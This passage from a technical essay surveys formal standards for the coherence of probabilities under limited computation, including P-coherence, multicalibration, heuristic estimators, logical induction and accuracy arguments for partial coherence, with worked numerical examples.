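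An auditor can use the same argument when A is supposed to imply B but the reasoner gives A a higher probability than B, by more than its permitted error can explain. The auditor sets the last toss to heads and then to tails in both claims, and asks for the four new estimates. Unless the reasoner has broken local consistency, most of the gap remains in one of the two cases, and the auditor continues there with the next toss. After n rounds, the auditor has either caught the reasoner breaking an axiom or found a world where A is true and B is false. With 100 tosses this takes about 400 further questions, instead of a search through 2¹⁰⁰ worlds. The estimates have to be precise, though. Following a gap of 0.06 through 100 tosses requires δ to be below 0.0001.

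Small errors also add up across claims. The probability that at least one of m claims is true should be no more than the sum of their probabilities, but the axioms only guarantee this up to an error of (2δ + β)m. To keep the total error within 0.05 for a thousand claims, δ can be at most about 0.000025. A reasoner that estimates every probability by counting over the same sample satisfies the inequality exactly, whatever the sample size.

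Chen and colleagues also consider this kind of reasoner, and show that local consistency is the only one of their axioms it can violate. Its answers are still coherent when this happens. The violation occurs because the listed strings don't behave like fair coin tosses. If the last bit on the list tends to be 1 whenever the bits before it follow some pattern, a circuit that tests for this combination will accept too often. Chen and colleagues use any such violation to construct a small program that predicts one bit of the strings from the earlier bits better than chance. A list of strings is therefore good enough for a given argument if the argument gives no way to predict the strings' bits.

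Random sampling satisfies the axioms with high probability. When Chen and colleagues wrote in February 2026, no one knew whether a polynomial-time program could do so without randomness. If one can, randomness is never essential for this kind of estimation. With or without randomness, the error is a fixed amount and not a percentage of the quantity being estimated, so the axioms help no more than sampling does with evidence of probability 2⁻⁴⁰.

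### Forbidding only the sure losses that a fast test finds

Another way to make coherence achievable in limited computing time is to weaken its definition. Benavoli and colleagues' weaker form, P-coherence, forbids only the sure losses that a particular polynomial-time test can detect.

A bet specifies a payoff in each possible world. Under ordinary coherence, a reasoner that accepts some bets must also accept their sums and positive multiples, along with any bet that never loses. P-coherence changes only the last requirement, so that the reasoner must accept any bet that the fast test can certify never loses. Auditing the reasoner means checking whether the test can certify that some combination of the accepted bets loses at least 1 in every world.

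One common test checks whether the payoff can be written as a sum of squares, which can never be negative. This is a semidefinite program, an optimization problem that can be solved in polynomial time to any desired precision. *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2019) gives another version that needs only linear programming.

A ring of five claims shows what such a test can miss. Suppose a ticket pays the fraction of the five neighbouring pairs in which one claim is true and the other false. In graph terms, the claims are the vertices of a five-cycle and the ticket pays the fraction of edges cut. The five pairs cannot all differ, because the truth value would then flip five times around the ring and end opposite to where it started. At most four can differ, so the ticket never pays more than 0.8, and a reasoner that buys it for 0.85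 loses at least 0.05 in all 32 worlds.

The payoff is 1/2 − (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁)/10. The test certifies that the payoff never exceeds a price q if q minus the payoff can be written as a sum of squares of linear expressions, using the fact that each xᵢ² is 1. This is possible only if q is at least (5 + √5)/8, or about 0.905. The reasoner that pays 0.85 therefore passes, as would any other paying between 0.8 and 0.905.

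The figure of 0.905 comes from replacing each truth value with an arrow of length 1 and counting a pair of arrows at angle θ as (1 − cos θ)/2 of a cut edge. If the arrows can only point up or down, this is the original problem, but the semidefinite program allows any direction. Turning each arrow 144 degrees from the one before it leads back to the starting direction after five steps, so every edge counts as 0.905 of a cut edge.

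These angles look like probabilities, but no distribution agrees with them. They imply that neighbouring claims differ with probability 0.905 and that claims two places apart differ with probability 0.345. Among any three claims, either no pair differs or exactly two pairs do, so the three probabilities of differing can add up to at most 2. For claims 1, 2 and 3 they add up to about 2.155. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this is what always happens when a P-coherent reasoner accepts an undetected sure loss: its bets fit no ordinary distribution, only ones in which some of the "probabilities" are negative. (They argue that quantum theory is a theory of this kind, and that its paradoxes come from comparing it with unrestricted probability.)

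A slightly stronger test would detect the reasoner's inconsistency. If dᵢⱼ is the probability that claims i and j differ, the rule about three claims gives d₁₂ + d₂₃ + d₁₃ ≤ 2 and d₃₄ + d₄₅ + d₃₅ ≤ 2. Claims 1 and 5 can differ only if one of them differs from claim 3, so d₁₅ ≤ d₁₃ + d₃₅. Adding the three inequalities shows that the probabilities for the five edges total at most 4, or 0.8 per edge on average, which is the true limit.

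A fast test of coherence may pass an incoherent reasoner, but it never rejects a coherent one. Benavoli and colleagues show that the range of prices the test allows always contains the range that full coherence allows, so any sure loss it reports is real.

For tickets that pay the fraction of edges cut, the test can miss only a limited amount. Michel Goemans and David Williamson proved in the 1990s that the true maximum is at least 0.878 times the semidefinite bound for every graph. The ratio for the five-cycle is 0.884, which is close to the worst case.

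The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, determines whether any other fast test could guarantee a better ratio. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which almost none can. Khot and colleagues later showed that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any ratio above 0.878 for cut edges is NP-hard. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Earlier results had ruled out only ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941.

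So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time test can give an auditor a better guarantee than 0.878 for all bets of this kind. Extra rules like the one about three claims can still close the gap on particular graphs, as they do for the five-cycle.

### Calibration against a limited critic

The guarantees so far concern how a reasoner's probabilities fit together or how well they match a distribution it already trusts. Calibration compares those probabilities with the facts, but only on average. Suppose a reasoner must assign a probability to "n is prime" for each whole number n from 1 to 1,000, without time to look for factors. There are 168 primes in this range, so a reasoner that always answers 0.168 is perfectly calibrated. It could do better by checking the last digit, since 167 of the 500 odd numbers are prime and only one of the even numbers is.

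Multicalibration rules out failures of this sort. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum introduced it in 2018 to make predictions fair to many overlapping groups of people. One chooses a class of tests, each a fast program that picks out a group of questions. A reasoner is multicalibrated if, within every one of these groups, about a fraction p of the claims it gives probability p are true. The tests act as a bounded critic, meaning a bettor or statistical test with limited computation that we use to judge the reasoner's probabilities.

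A simple algorithm achieves this, given a supply of questions with known answers. It starts by giving every question the same probability. It then searches for a group and a stated probability p for which the true fraction differs from p by more than a tolerance α. When it finds such a pair, it changes those predictions to the observed fraction, and it repeats the search until it finds no more.

In the primes example, the test "n is even" changes the predictions to 0.002 for even numbers and 0.334 for odd ones. The test "n is divisible by 3" then splits the odd numbers. Of the 167 that are divisible by 3, only 3 is prime, so they get 0.006. Of the other 333, 166 are prime, so they get about 0.5. The Brier score falls from 0.140 to 0.112 after the first test and to 0.085 after the second. If the class contains no other tests, the algorithm stops here, and the reasoner gives 25 the same probability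 of being prime as 23.

The Brier score also shows that the algorithm must stop. If a faulty set contains at least a fraction γ of all the questions, correcting it lowers the score by at least γα². A reasoner that starts by answering 0.5 to everything has a score of 0.25, and the score cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(4γα²) corrections. If we ignore sets with less than 1 percent of the questions and tolerate errors of 0.05, that is 10,000 corrections, however many tests are in the class. (Practical versions also round the predictions, so that faults can't hide among many slightly different values.)

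Training does take longer when the class is larger. In the simplest version, each search goes through every test, so the work grows in proportion to the number of tests. The number of example questions needed grows only with the logarithm of that number, for the same reason that a million questions need few more sampled worlds than a thousand. But a class containing every program up to 100 binary digits long has about 2¹⁰⁰ members, and searching it is infeasible unless the class has some structure that a learning algorithm can exploit.

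After training, the reasoner answers a new question by going through the stored corrections in order, running at most 10,000 tests. So it needs a larger budget than any single test it has to satisfy, by a factor that depends on the tolerances and not on how many tests it has to satisfy. Multicalibration is therefore a plausible requirement for a reasoner with a fixed budget, provided that the training has already been done and the new questions resemble the old ones.

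Outcome indistinguishability, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2021, turns the same idea into a guessing game. A critic receives a question with either its real outcome or one simulated by tossing a coin weighted by the reasoner's probability. The reasoner succeeds if no critic in a chosen class accepts real outcomes noticeably more or less often than simulated ones. In the primes example, a critic could accept whenever a multiple of 5 is labeled "prime". Among the 1,000 numbers, this happens once with the real labels. With simulated labels it happens about 33 times, because the reasoner gives 67 multiples of 5 a probability of about 0.5.

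The strength of the guarantee required depends on what the critic can see. If the critic sees only the question and the outcome, the reasoner needs only multiaccuracy, where its average stated probability in each group matches the fraction of true claims in that group. If the critic also sees the reasoner's stated probability, the reasoner needs multicalibration. Dwork and colleagues also consider critics that can ask for the reasoner's predictions on other questions or read its code.

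Critics that can query the reasoner on other questions can also detect incoherence. The calibrated reasoner described earlier gave 0.6 to both a claim and its negation for 100 claims. A critic can select the statements whose negation also received 0.6. Exactly half of these 200 statements are true, so the reasoner fails. The same method works for any kind of Dutch book that is common enough among the questions and that a critic in the class can spot. It does not penalize inconsistencies that are rare or that take a long proof to find.

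### Estimates that take arguments into account

Multicalibration needs many similar questions with known answers. Someone estimating a single quantity may have no such record, only a few incomplete arguments. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a program could turn such arguments into a sensible number. This program, which they call a heuristic estimator, takes a formal expression for a quantity and a set of arguments about it, and efficiently returns a best guess. It uses only the arguments it is given, so their quality limits the quality of the guess.

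The central idea is to treat two things as independent until an argument shows how they are related. About one in every ln N numbers up to N is prime, so a first guess is that n and n + 2 are both prime for about one in every (ln N)² values of n. The estimate rises once someone points out that if n is an odd prime, n + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime than a random number. The combined effect of all known corrections is to raise the estimate by about 30 percent. The same reasoning about n and n + 1 gives a badly wrong answer until someone notices that one of the two is always even.

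Such arguments can work where sampling would take too long. Christiano and colleagues point out that it takes about 2²⁵⁶ samples to tell a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹². But if an argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 only when 256 apparently unrelated bits all equal 1, an estimator can quickly multiply 256 factors of ½ to get an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, but they know of no estimator that has all six. It should return constants correctly, and its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates. If it receives a proof that a quantity is at least 0, its estimate of that quantity should be at least 0. Irrelevant arguments should not change its estimates, and neither should repeating or rearranging the arguments. It should estimate a product by multiplying its estimates of the factors, unless an argument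 connects the factors.

Some of these properties are achievable together. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a polynomial-time algorithm for estimating how often a circuit outputs 1. The algorithm is exactly locally consistent, meaning that its estimate for a circuit equals the average of its estimates with one input fixed to 0 and to 1. Its estimates also satisfy every linear inequality between such probabilities for which it receives a proof. The algorithm collects these inequalities, adds the equations that must hold between different versions of the same circuit, finds numbers that satisfy them all, and extends those numbers to the circuit in question.

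However, the algorithm needs a separate proof for each case. Even given a proof that some probability is at least 0 for every input, it can give a negative estimate for an input that no argument mentions. Neyman shows that no estimator with the averaging property can respect general proofs of this kind. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) points out that the algorithm also changes its estimates in response to uninformative arguments.

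Their own paper looks for a further property, which is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations states that your expectation of what you will expect after learning more equals your expectation now. If you knew that new information would push your estimate up, you should already have raised it. The corresponding rule for an estimator G is

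G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′),

where Y is the quantity, Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of that set.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Each digit has an expected value of 4.5 before it is calculated, so the initial estimate is 90. Calculating the first digit, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. At that point, the estimator's prediction of its estimate after the second digit should also be 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90, and after all twenty calculations it reaches the true value of 78.

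Under this rule, more work can still make an answer worse. Christiano and colleagues give the example of A + B + C, where each term is either 1 or −1 and the estimator first estimates each as 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate of the sum from 0 to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who chooses which proofs to supply can usually mislead the estimator on purpose.

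An estimator could follow the rule by checking whether the quantity it has to estimate is its own later estimate and, if so, repeating its current one. Christiano and colleagues say this would satisfy the equation "by fiat". They want the property to follow from how the estimator handles arguments in general, and they leave open whether the other requirements would rule out this shortcut.

They therefore try a version that refers to facts outside the estimator. Over some distribution of problems, the estimator's errors should be uncorrelated with each of a given set of simple predictions. This is multiaccuracy again, which they adapt from fairness research. An estimator with several partial estimates of the same quantity can meet the condition by combining them with linear regression, which chooses the weights that minimize the squared error.

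Finding the weights can be infeasible. Christiano and colleagues study a sum of exponentially many terms, and partial estimates that each use a shortcut to add up some of those terms. Weighting two such estimates correctly requires knowing how many terms they share, and the researchers prove that counting the shared terms is #P-hard. They conjecture that no polynomial-time way of combining the estimates meets the condition exactly. Sampling gives a good approximation in polynomial time, unless some of the estimates are nearly redundant.

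Even when regression is easy, it can give impossible estimates. Christiano and colleagues describe three quick estimates of the permanent of a table of numbers, based on its row totals, its column totals and its overall total. For a table of three rows and three columns with a single 1 and eight 0s, the permanent is 0, but the best linear combination of the three estimates is negative, and a table with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent. Another natural combination never goes below 0 for such tables, but its errors are predictable. The condition also depends on a distribution of problems, and someone with one problem and a few arguments has no obvious distribution to use. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the condition is not an adequate substitute for the original rule. They still believe that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they have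 not found a formal version of this idea that satisfies them.

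## Betting against a reasoner over unlimited time

Multicalibration requires a reasoner to pass a fixed class of tests, within a fixed tolerance, on questions like those it trained on. Logical induction covers every sentence of arithmetic and every betting strategy computable in polynomial time, but its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### A market in sentences

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day, the reasoner lists a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and must be willing to buy or sell any number of shares at those prices. A share is worth 1 if its sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The days are just numbered rounds, and the reasoner may spend more computing time on each day than on the one before.

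Many sentences take a long time to settle, so the market must value shares in the meantime. A separate program, called the deductive process, keeps a growing list of proved sentences. On day n, for example, the list could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence on the list true and is consistent with the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world, and new proofs rule worlds out.

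A trader is a program that writes its orders for day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in an order. A trader exploits the reasoner if, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, its possible net loss is bounded and its possible net gain is unbounded. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it.

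Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has by then risked 4.50 on nine shares. From day 10 on, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader exploits the reasoner, gaining 0.50 a day and 500 in total by day 1,000. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 0.20 and ten of B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the twenty shares are together worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

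The criterion is more lenient than de Finetti's, because a single win does not violate it. A trader that has computed the 87,653rd digit of pi can win some money from a reasoner that prices each possible digit at 0.1. The trader's winnings grow without limit only if the reasoner keeps those prices indefinitely.

### Why a sentence and its negation must come to sum to 1

Let sₙ be the sum of the prices of A and not-A on day n. Consider a trader that sells sₙ − 1 shares of each, where selling a negative number means buying. It receives (sₙ − 1)sₙ. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so it owes sₙ − 1. Its gain for the day is

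(sₙ − 1)sₙ − (sₙ − 1) = (sₙ − 1)².

At prices of 0.6 and 0.5, the trader sells 0.1 shares of each for 0.11, owes 0.10 and keeps 0.01. It never loses money, its orders vary continuously with the prices, and it takes very little time to write them. The criterion therefore requires its total gain over all days to be finite. If sₙ differed from 1 by 0.1 or more, or by any other fixed positive margin, on infinitely many days, the total would be infinite. So sₙ must tend to 1.

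The trader could also look at a new sentence each day. The argument therefore applies to sentences that the reasoner first meets on day n, as long as a program can write out the nth sentence in polynomial time.

The trader's total gain can be finite even if the reasoner makes many errors. If sₙ is 1.1 for the first billion days and exactly 1 afterwards, the trader gains 10 million and then nothing more, which the criterion permits.

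### Finding prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program and prove that it satisfies the criterion. The program sets each day's prices by working out what the traders would do.

The construction starts by listing the traders. There is no general way to tell whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial and cuts the program off when its time runs out. On day n, the first n traders take part. Each has one copy for every whole-number budget b, and a copy's orders shrink whenever they could take its losses beyond b in some plausible world. Copy b of trader k gets a weight of 2^(−k−b), so all the copies together can never lose more than 2. If any single trader exploits the prices, so does the weighted combination, because one copy's winnings grow without limit while the others together lose at most 2.

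The program next finds prices at which the combination cannot profit. Suppose there is only one sentence, and the combination would buy 3(0.6 − p) shares of it at price p. The program sets the price at 0.6, where the combination does not trade. If the combination would instead buy 3(1.2 − p) shares, it buys at every price up to 1, so the program sets the price at 1. The combination then buys 0.6 shares but cannot profit, because a share pays at most 1.

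With many sentences, the orders for one may depend on the prices of the others. One rule for adjusting the prices is to raise each by the number of shares the combination would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. If the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combination buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only those priced at 0. The orders must be continuous because otherwise such prices may not exist. If a sentence states that its own price today is below 0.5, and traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, no price would stop them from profiting.

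The program approximates such a list by trying price lists one after another until it finds one that lets the combination gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. The combination's total gain then stays below 1, so no trader exploits the prices. The search is extremely slow. With ten sentences and prices in whole hundredths, there are about 10²⁰ lists to try.

This program does better than the criterion requires. Suppose the trader that bets on A and not-A is number k on the list. Its copies have a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ, the other copies lose at most 2, and the combination gains less than 1, so the trader's gains from day k on total at most 3 × 2ᵏ. Each day on which sₙ is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to this total, so there can be at most 300 × 2ᵏ such days. This limit is 600 days if the trader is first on the list and about 3.4 × 10¹⁷ days if it is fiftieth. At one day per second,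 the larger number would take almost 11 billion years. The bound also doesn't limit when the bad days occur.

### What else the criterion implies

Other properties can be proved in much the same way, by describing a trader that would exploit any reasoner without the property. For example, every price must converge. If a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share low and sell it high, gaining at least 0.20 each time and never holding more than one share.

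The limits of the prices are coherent, so the price of every theorem tends to 1. This doesn't contradict the proof that no program can compute a coherent assignment, because the reasoner never reaches the limit.

The criterion also rules out the dogmatist, whose probabilities are coherent but worthless. If the theory neither proves nor refutes a sentence, the limit of its price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that the price sank towards 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It would never spend more than 1 in total but would own more and more shares, and there is a plausible world in which every one of them pays 1.

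Coherence in the limit alone would allow a reasoner to give a theorem any probability until the proof arrives. Timely learning rules this out for theorems that follow a recognizable pattern. If a program can write out a sequence of theorems in polynomial time, the probability the reasoner gives the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however long the proofs are. This means that for every margin ε there is a day N after which all these probabilities are within ε of 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The reasoner learns to be nearly certain by day n that the output for input n is one of the three, even if running the program would take far longer. It also learns to give the three possible outputs probabilities that add up to about 1, before it can tell which is right.

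A similar theorem applies to digits further and further along in pi. The reasoner learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 0.1, provided that no strategy available to the traders can pick out digits among which the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten.

The reasoner's calibration is guaranteed only under certain conditions. Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of sentences, each of which the theory can prove or disprove, and the reasoner prices infinitely many of them between 0.79 and 0.81. If the fraction of these that are true converges, it converges to a value in that range. (The exact theorem gives sentences near the edges of the range only partial weight.) But the fraction need not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where one unpredictable digit of pi determines whether a whole block is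 true or false. A price of 0.5 is sensible throughout, but if the block of a billion turns out true, at least 90 percent of all the sentences so far are true. The reasoner would then look badly calibrated even though its reasoning was sound. If it can learn whether earlier sentences are true before it has to price the next one, its average error tends to 0.

The reasoner also comes to trust its later beliefs. As n grows, its price for the nth sentence on day n approaches the price it then expects to give that sentence on a chosen later day. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues want the same property for heuristic estimators, and this reasoner has it approximately and in the limit. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above p, it already gives the sentence at least p on that supposition. Paradoxical sentences are an exception, such as one stating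 that its own later price will be below 0.5. If that price will be 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the reasoner learns to give the sentence a probability near 0 on that supposition.

### No guarantee for any particular day

Altering the prices on finitely many days never changes whether a reasoner satisfies the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on the 23rd day. Suppose some trader exploits the altered prices. A second trader, facing the original prices, can store the altered ones and place the same orders as the first trader once the affected days are over. Their gains differ only by what they made or lost on finitely many days, which is a fixed amount, so if one wins without limit at bounded risk, the other does too.

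Any prices for the first million days, however foolish, can therefore begin a sequence that satisfies the criterion. An auditor who sees only these prices cannot tell whether the reasoner will satisfy it.

Timely learning has the same limitation. For each pattern there is a day by which the reasoner has nearly learned it, but the theorem does not give a single day that works for every pattern, and there is no general way to compute the day. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence S is a theorem by searching in parallel for a proof of S and for a margin and a day, later than the one computed for that margin, on which the price of S is still outside the margin. The first search succeeds if S is a theorem, and the second succeeds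 if it is not, because the price of S then has a limit below 1. But no program can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so no program can compute these days.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and do not intend logical inductors for practical use. The running time of their program is not well defined until someone fixes the order in which it lists the traders and the candidate prices. They leave the tradeoff between running time and speed of convergence as an open problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

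### Other standards for probabilities

Before logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues had proposed a weaker standard in *Inductive Coherence*. It has three conditions, all about sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time:

- The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
- If each sentence in a sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence in round n converges.
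- If exactly one sentence in each of a series of triples is provably true, the probabilities of the nth triple in round n come to sum to 1.

The condition on triples requires the probability of the nth theorem in a sequence to tend to 1, because a theorem and two copies of a contradiction form such a triple. Applying the conditions to programs that write the same sentence every round shows that the probabilities are coherent in the limit. Logical induction implies all three conditions and adds requirements about frequencies, such as the probability of 0.1 for a remote digit. Both the three conditions and logical induction give guarantees about the round in which the reasoner learns a pattern, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that computing a single probability in that round may take exponential time or worse.

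In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel evaluate a program by its mean squared error, without a market or a sequence of days. The program runs in polynomial time and estimates the answers to questions of size n drawn from a given distribution. It is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has an error that is lower by more than an amount that vanishes as n grows.

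In the limit, an optimal estimator satisfies something close to multiaccuracy, but for all polynomial-time tests rather than a chosen class. If its errors stayed correlated with some test, another program could use that test to correct the estimates and lower the mean squared error, much as the multicalibration algorithm does. Kosoy and Appel's definition includes the limit on computation, but it only constrains errors as the questions grow without end, so it allows any error on questions of one particular size.

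### Judging choices instead of probabilities

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar ideas to decisions. In each round, an agent picks one of several options and estimates that option's reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It then learns only the reward for the option it picked. The critics, called hypotheses, are programs that each output a recommended option and a promised reward.

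The agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average over the long run. The agent must also justify rejecting any hypothesis that promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds. To do so, it must test the hypothesis by following its recommendation in some rounds, and the rewards in those rounds must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose each round offers a choice between a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, and a bet that pays the value (0 or 1) of a remote binary digit of pi. One hypothesis always recommends the payment and promises exactly x. Because this hypothesis never falls short, the agent can pass it over only finitely often, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis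 yield 0.5 on average, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 too. The same is true for any promise below 0.5. Because the agent's rewards have to keep up with its estimates, it must take the bet when x is below 0.5 and the payment when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Judging a reasoner's choices also avoids a contradiction that arises when the reasoner has to predict itself. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and a second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it was about to choose, and would then see that the other was better. An agent that meets the standard of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

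The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. If the hypotheses take time proportional to g(t) in round t, Oesterheld and colleagues can build an agent that takes time proportional to g(t)q(t), where q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly. The agent holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to what it has earned plus a small allowance, and the agent follows the highest bidder.

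An agent needs more than g(t) computing time to meet the requirement if it keeps facing rounds with at least two options in which its estimate is below 1. If g(t) were enough, some hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent was not going to choose, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would never have grounds for ignoring it.

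This result ties the agent's resources closely to those of its critics, but it still concerns the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could specify how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem. Their agent must learn to treat remote binary digits of pi as even bets, but it need not do so at first. They contrast their standard with bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Bounded optimality requires the best program in a set of programs with limited computation. It applies to a fixed amount of computation, but designing a program that meets it is generally hard. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their own standard could also require coherence.

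### From the long run to a fixed budget

The logical induction theorems do not establish a requirement that is fair at budget B, not even rough coherence. A program can satisfy the logical induction criterion, and the criterion leads to coherence, but a reasoner with B steps can complete only finitely many days, and any prices on those days are compatible with the criterion. The traders' time also grows from day to day, whereas a language model's cap of, say, 8,000 reasoning tokens stays the same from one question to the next.

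Defenders can reply that logical induction is meant to define "unexploitable" for a reasoner that is not logically omniscient, not to set a deadline. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which no program can carry out exactly but whose basic idea of weighting many experts by accuracy and simplicity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They also show that many properties earlier writers had proposed separately all follow from the logical induction criterion. This is a good reason to judge a reasoner by the inconsistencies that a limited critic could find and exploit, but it does not settle how limited the critic should be or how much it may win.

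Defenders also point out that the traders can be chosen to fit the reasoner's budget of computing time. The framework also works with linear-time traders, which yield a less capable but faster reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a collection of very fast traders and an approximate method of finding prices in a narrow subject area. They consider it an open empirical question whether the resulting reasoner would learn logical patterns well.

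Using a smaller class of traders does not by itself create a deadline, because a trader counts as exploiting the reasoner only if its winnings have no limit. A finite standard must also cap the winnings. Suppose there are 100 traders, each of which can lose at most 1, and the reasoner sets its prices so that an equal mixture of them gains at most 0.01 in total. If one trader wins G and the others lose as much as they can, the mixture gains (G − 99)/100, so G is at most 100 however many days pass. Over a million questions, no trader can win more than 0.0001 per question on average.

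An auditor could hold a reasoner to this standard, but only over a long record, because the cap of 100 allows large errors on any particular question. The reasoner also needs enough computing time to run all 100 critics and find the prices. If the critics can trade only one sentence a day, the reasoner can find its price quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices, and 20 halvings shrink that range to about a millionth of its original width. If the critics can trade many related sentences at once, which they must do to profit from most inconsistencies, the reasoner again has to search for a list of prices that fit together.

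## Arguments about whether partial coherence is worth having

A reasoner with a deadline can rarely make all its probabilities coherent, but it can often make them more coherent. The philosopher Lyle Zynda compared coherence to the design for a perfect cylinder. No machinist can make one, but a part that is closer to the design usually works better. Philosophers disagree about the extent to which more coherent probabilities are likewise better.

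### Moving to the nearest coherent numbers

The main argument for partial coherence is that making probabilities more coherent can reduce their total squared error whether the claims are true or false. Suppose someone gives A a probability of 0.6 and not-A a probability of 0.5. The nearest coherent probabilities, in straight-line distance, are 0.55 and 0.45. If A is true, moving to them reduces the total squared error from 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 to 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405. If A is false, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.605. The error falls by 0.005 either way, and the person can know this without knowing anything about A.

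The same holds for any list of claims. Let p be the stated list, c the nearest coherent list and w any possible world, written as 1s and 0s. The coherent lists include every possible world and every point on the line from c to w. The angle at c between the directions to p and to w must therefore be at least 90 degrees, since otherwise a small step from c towards w would reach a coherent list even closer to p. By Pythagoras's theorem,

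|p − w|² ≥ |p − c|² + |c − w|².

The left side is the total squared error before the move, and the last term is the total after it. So the total falls by at least the squared distance moved, which in the example is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

De Finetti gave an argument of this kind for coherence as well as the one about bets. In *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane give conditions under which other strictly proper scoring rules can replace squared error. A scoring rule is strictly proper if people expect their best score only when they state the probabilities they believe.

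A reasoner benefits even from partly correcting an inconsistency. Moving halfway, from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.575 and 0.475, gives three quarters of the guaranteed gain. The gain from a full correction grows with the square of the inconsistency. It is 0.005 for two probabilities that add up to 1.1 instead of 1, and 0.08 for two that add up to 1.4. A reasoner with little time should therefore correct its largest inconsistencies first, and may lose little by leaving small ones alone.

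However, only the total error is sure to fall. If A is true, the error on A alone rises from 0.16 to 0.2025, while the error on not-A falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. Someone who plans to act only on the number for A therefore has no guarantee of a smaller error. They could count errors on A nine times as heavily, which would make 0.59 and 0.41 the nearest coherent numbers. That guarantees a lower weighted total, but the error on A still rises slightly if A is true.

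The result also compares a list only with its own corrected version. A reasoner that gives A 0.9 and not-A 0.2 is incoherent, but if A is true its total error is 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a coherent reasoner that gives each claim 0.5. De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that preferring more accurate beliefs and preferring less incoherent ones are compatible under suitable measures but not equivalent. An auditor who finds one model less incoherent than another can't conclude that it is more accurate.

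### Degrees of incoherence

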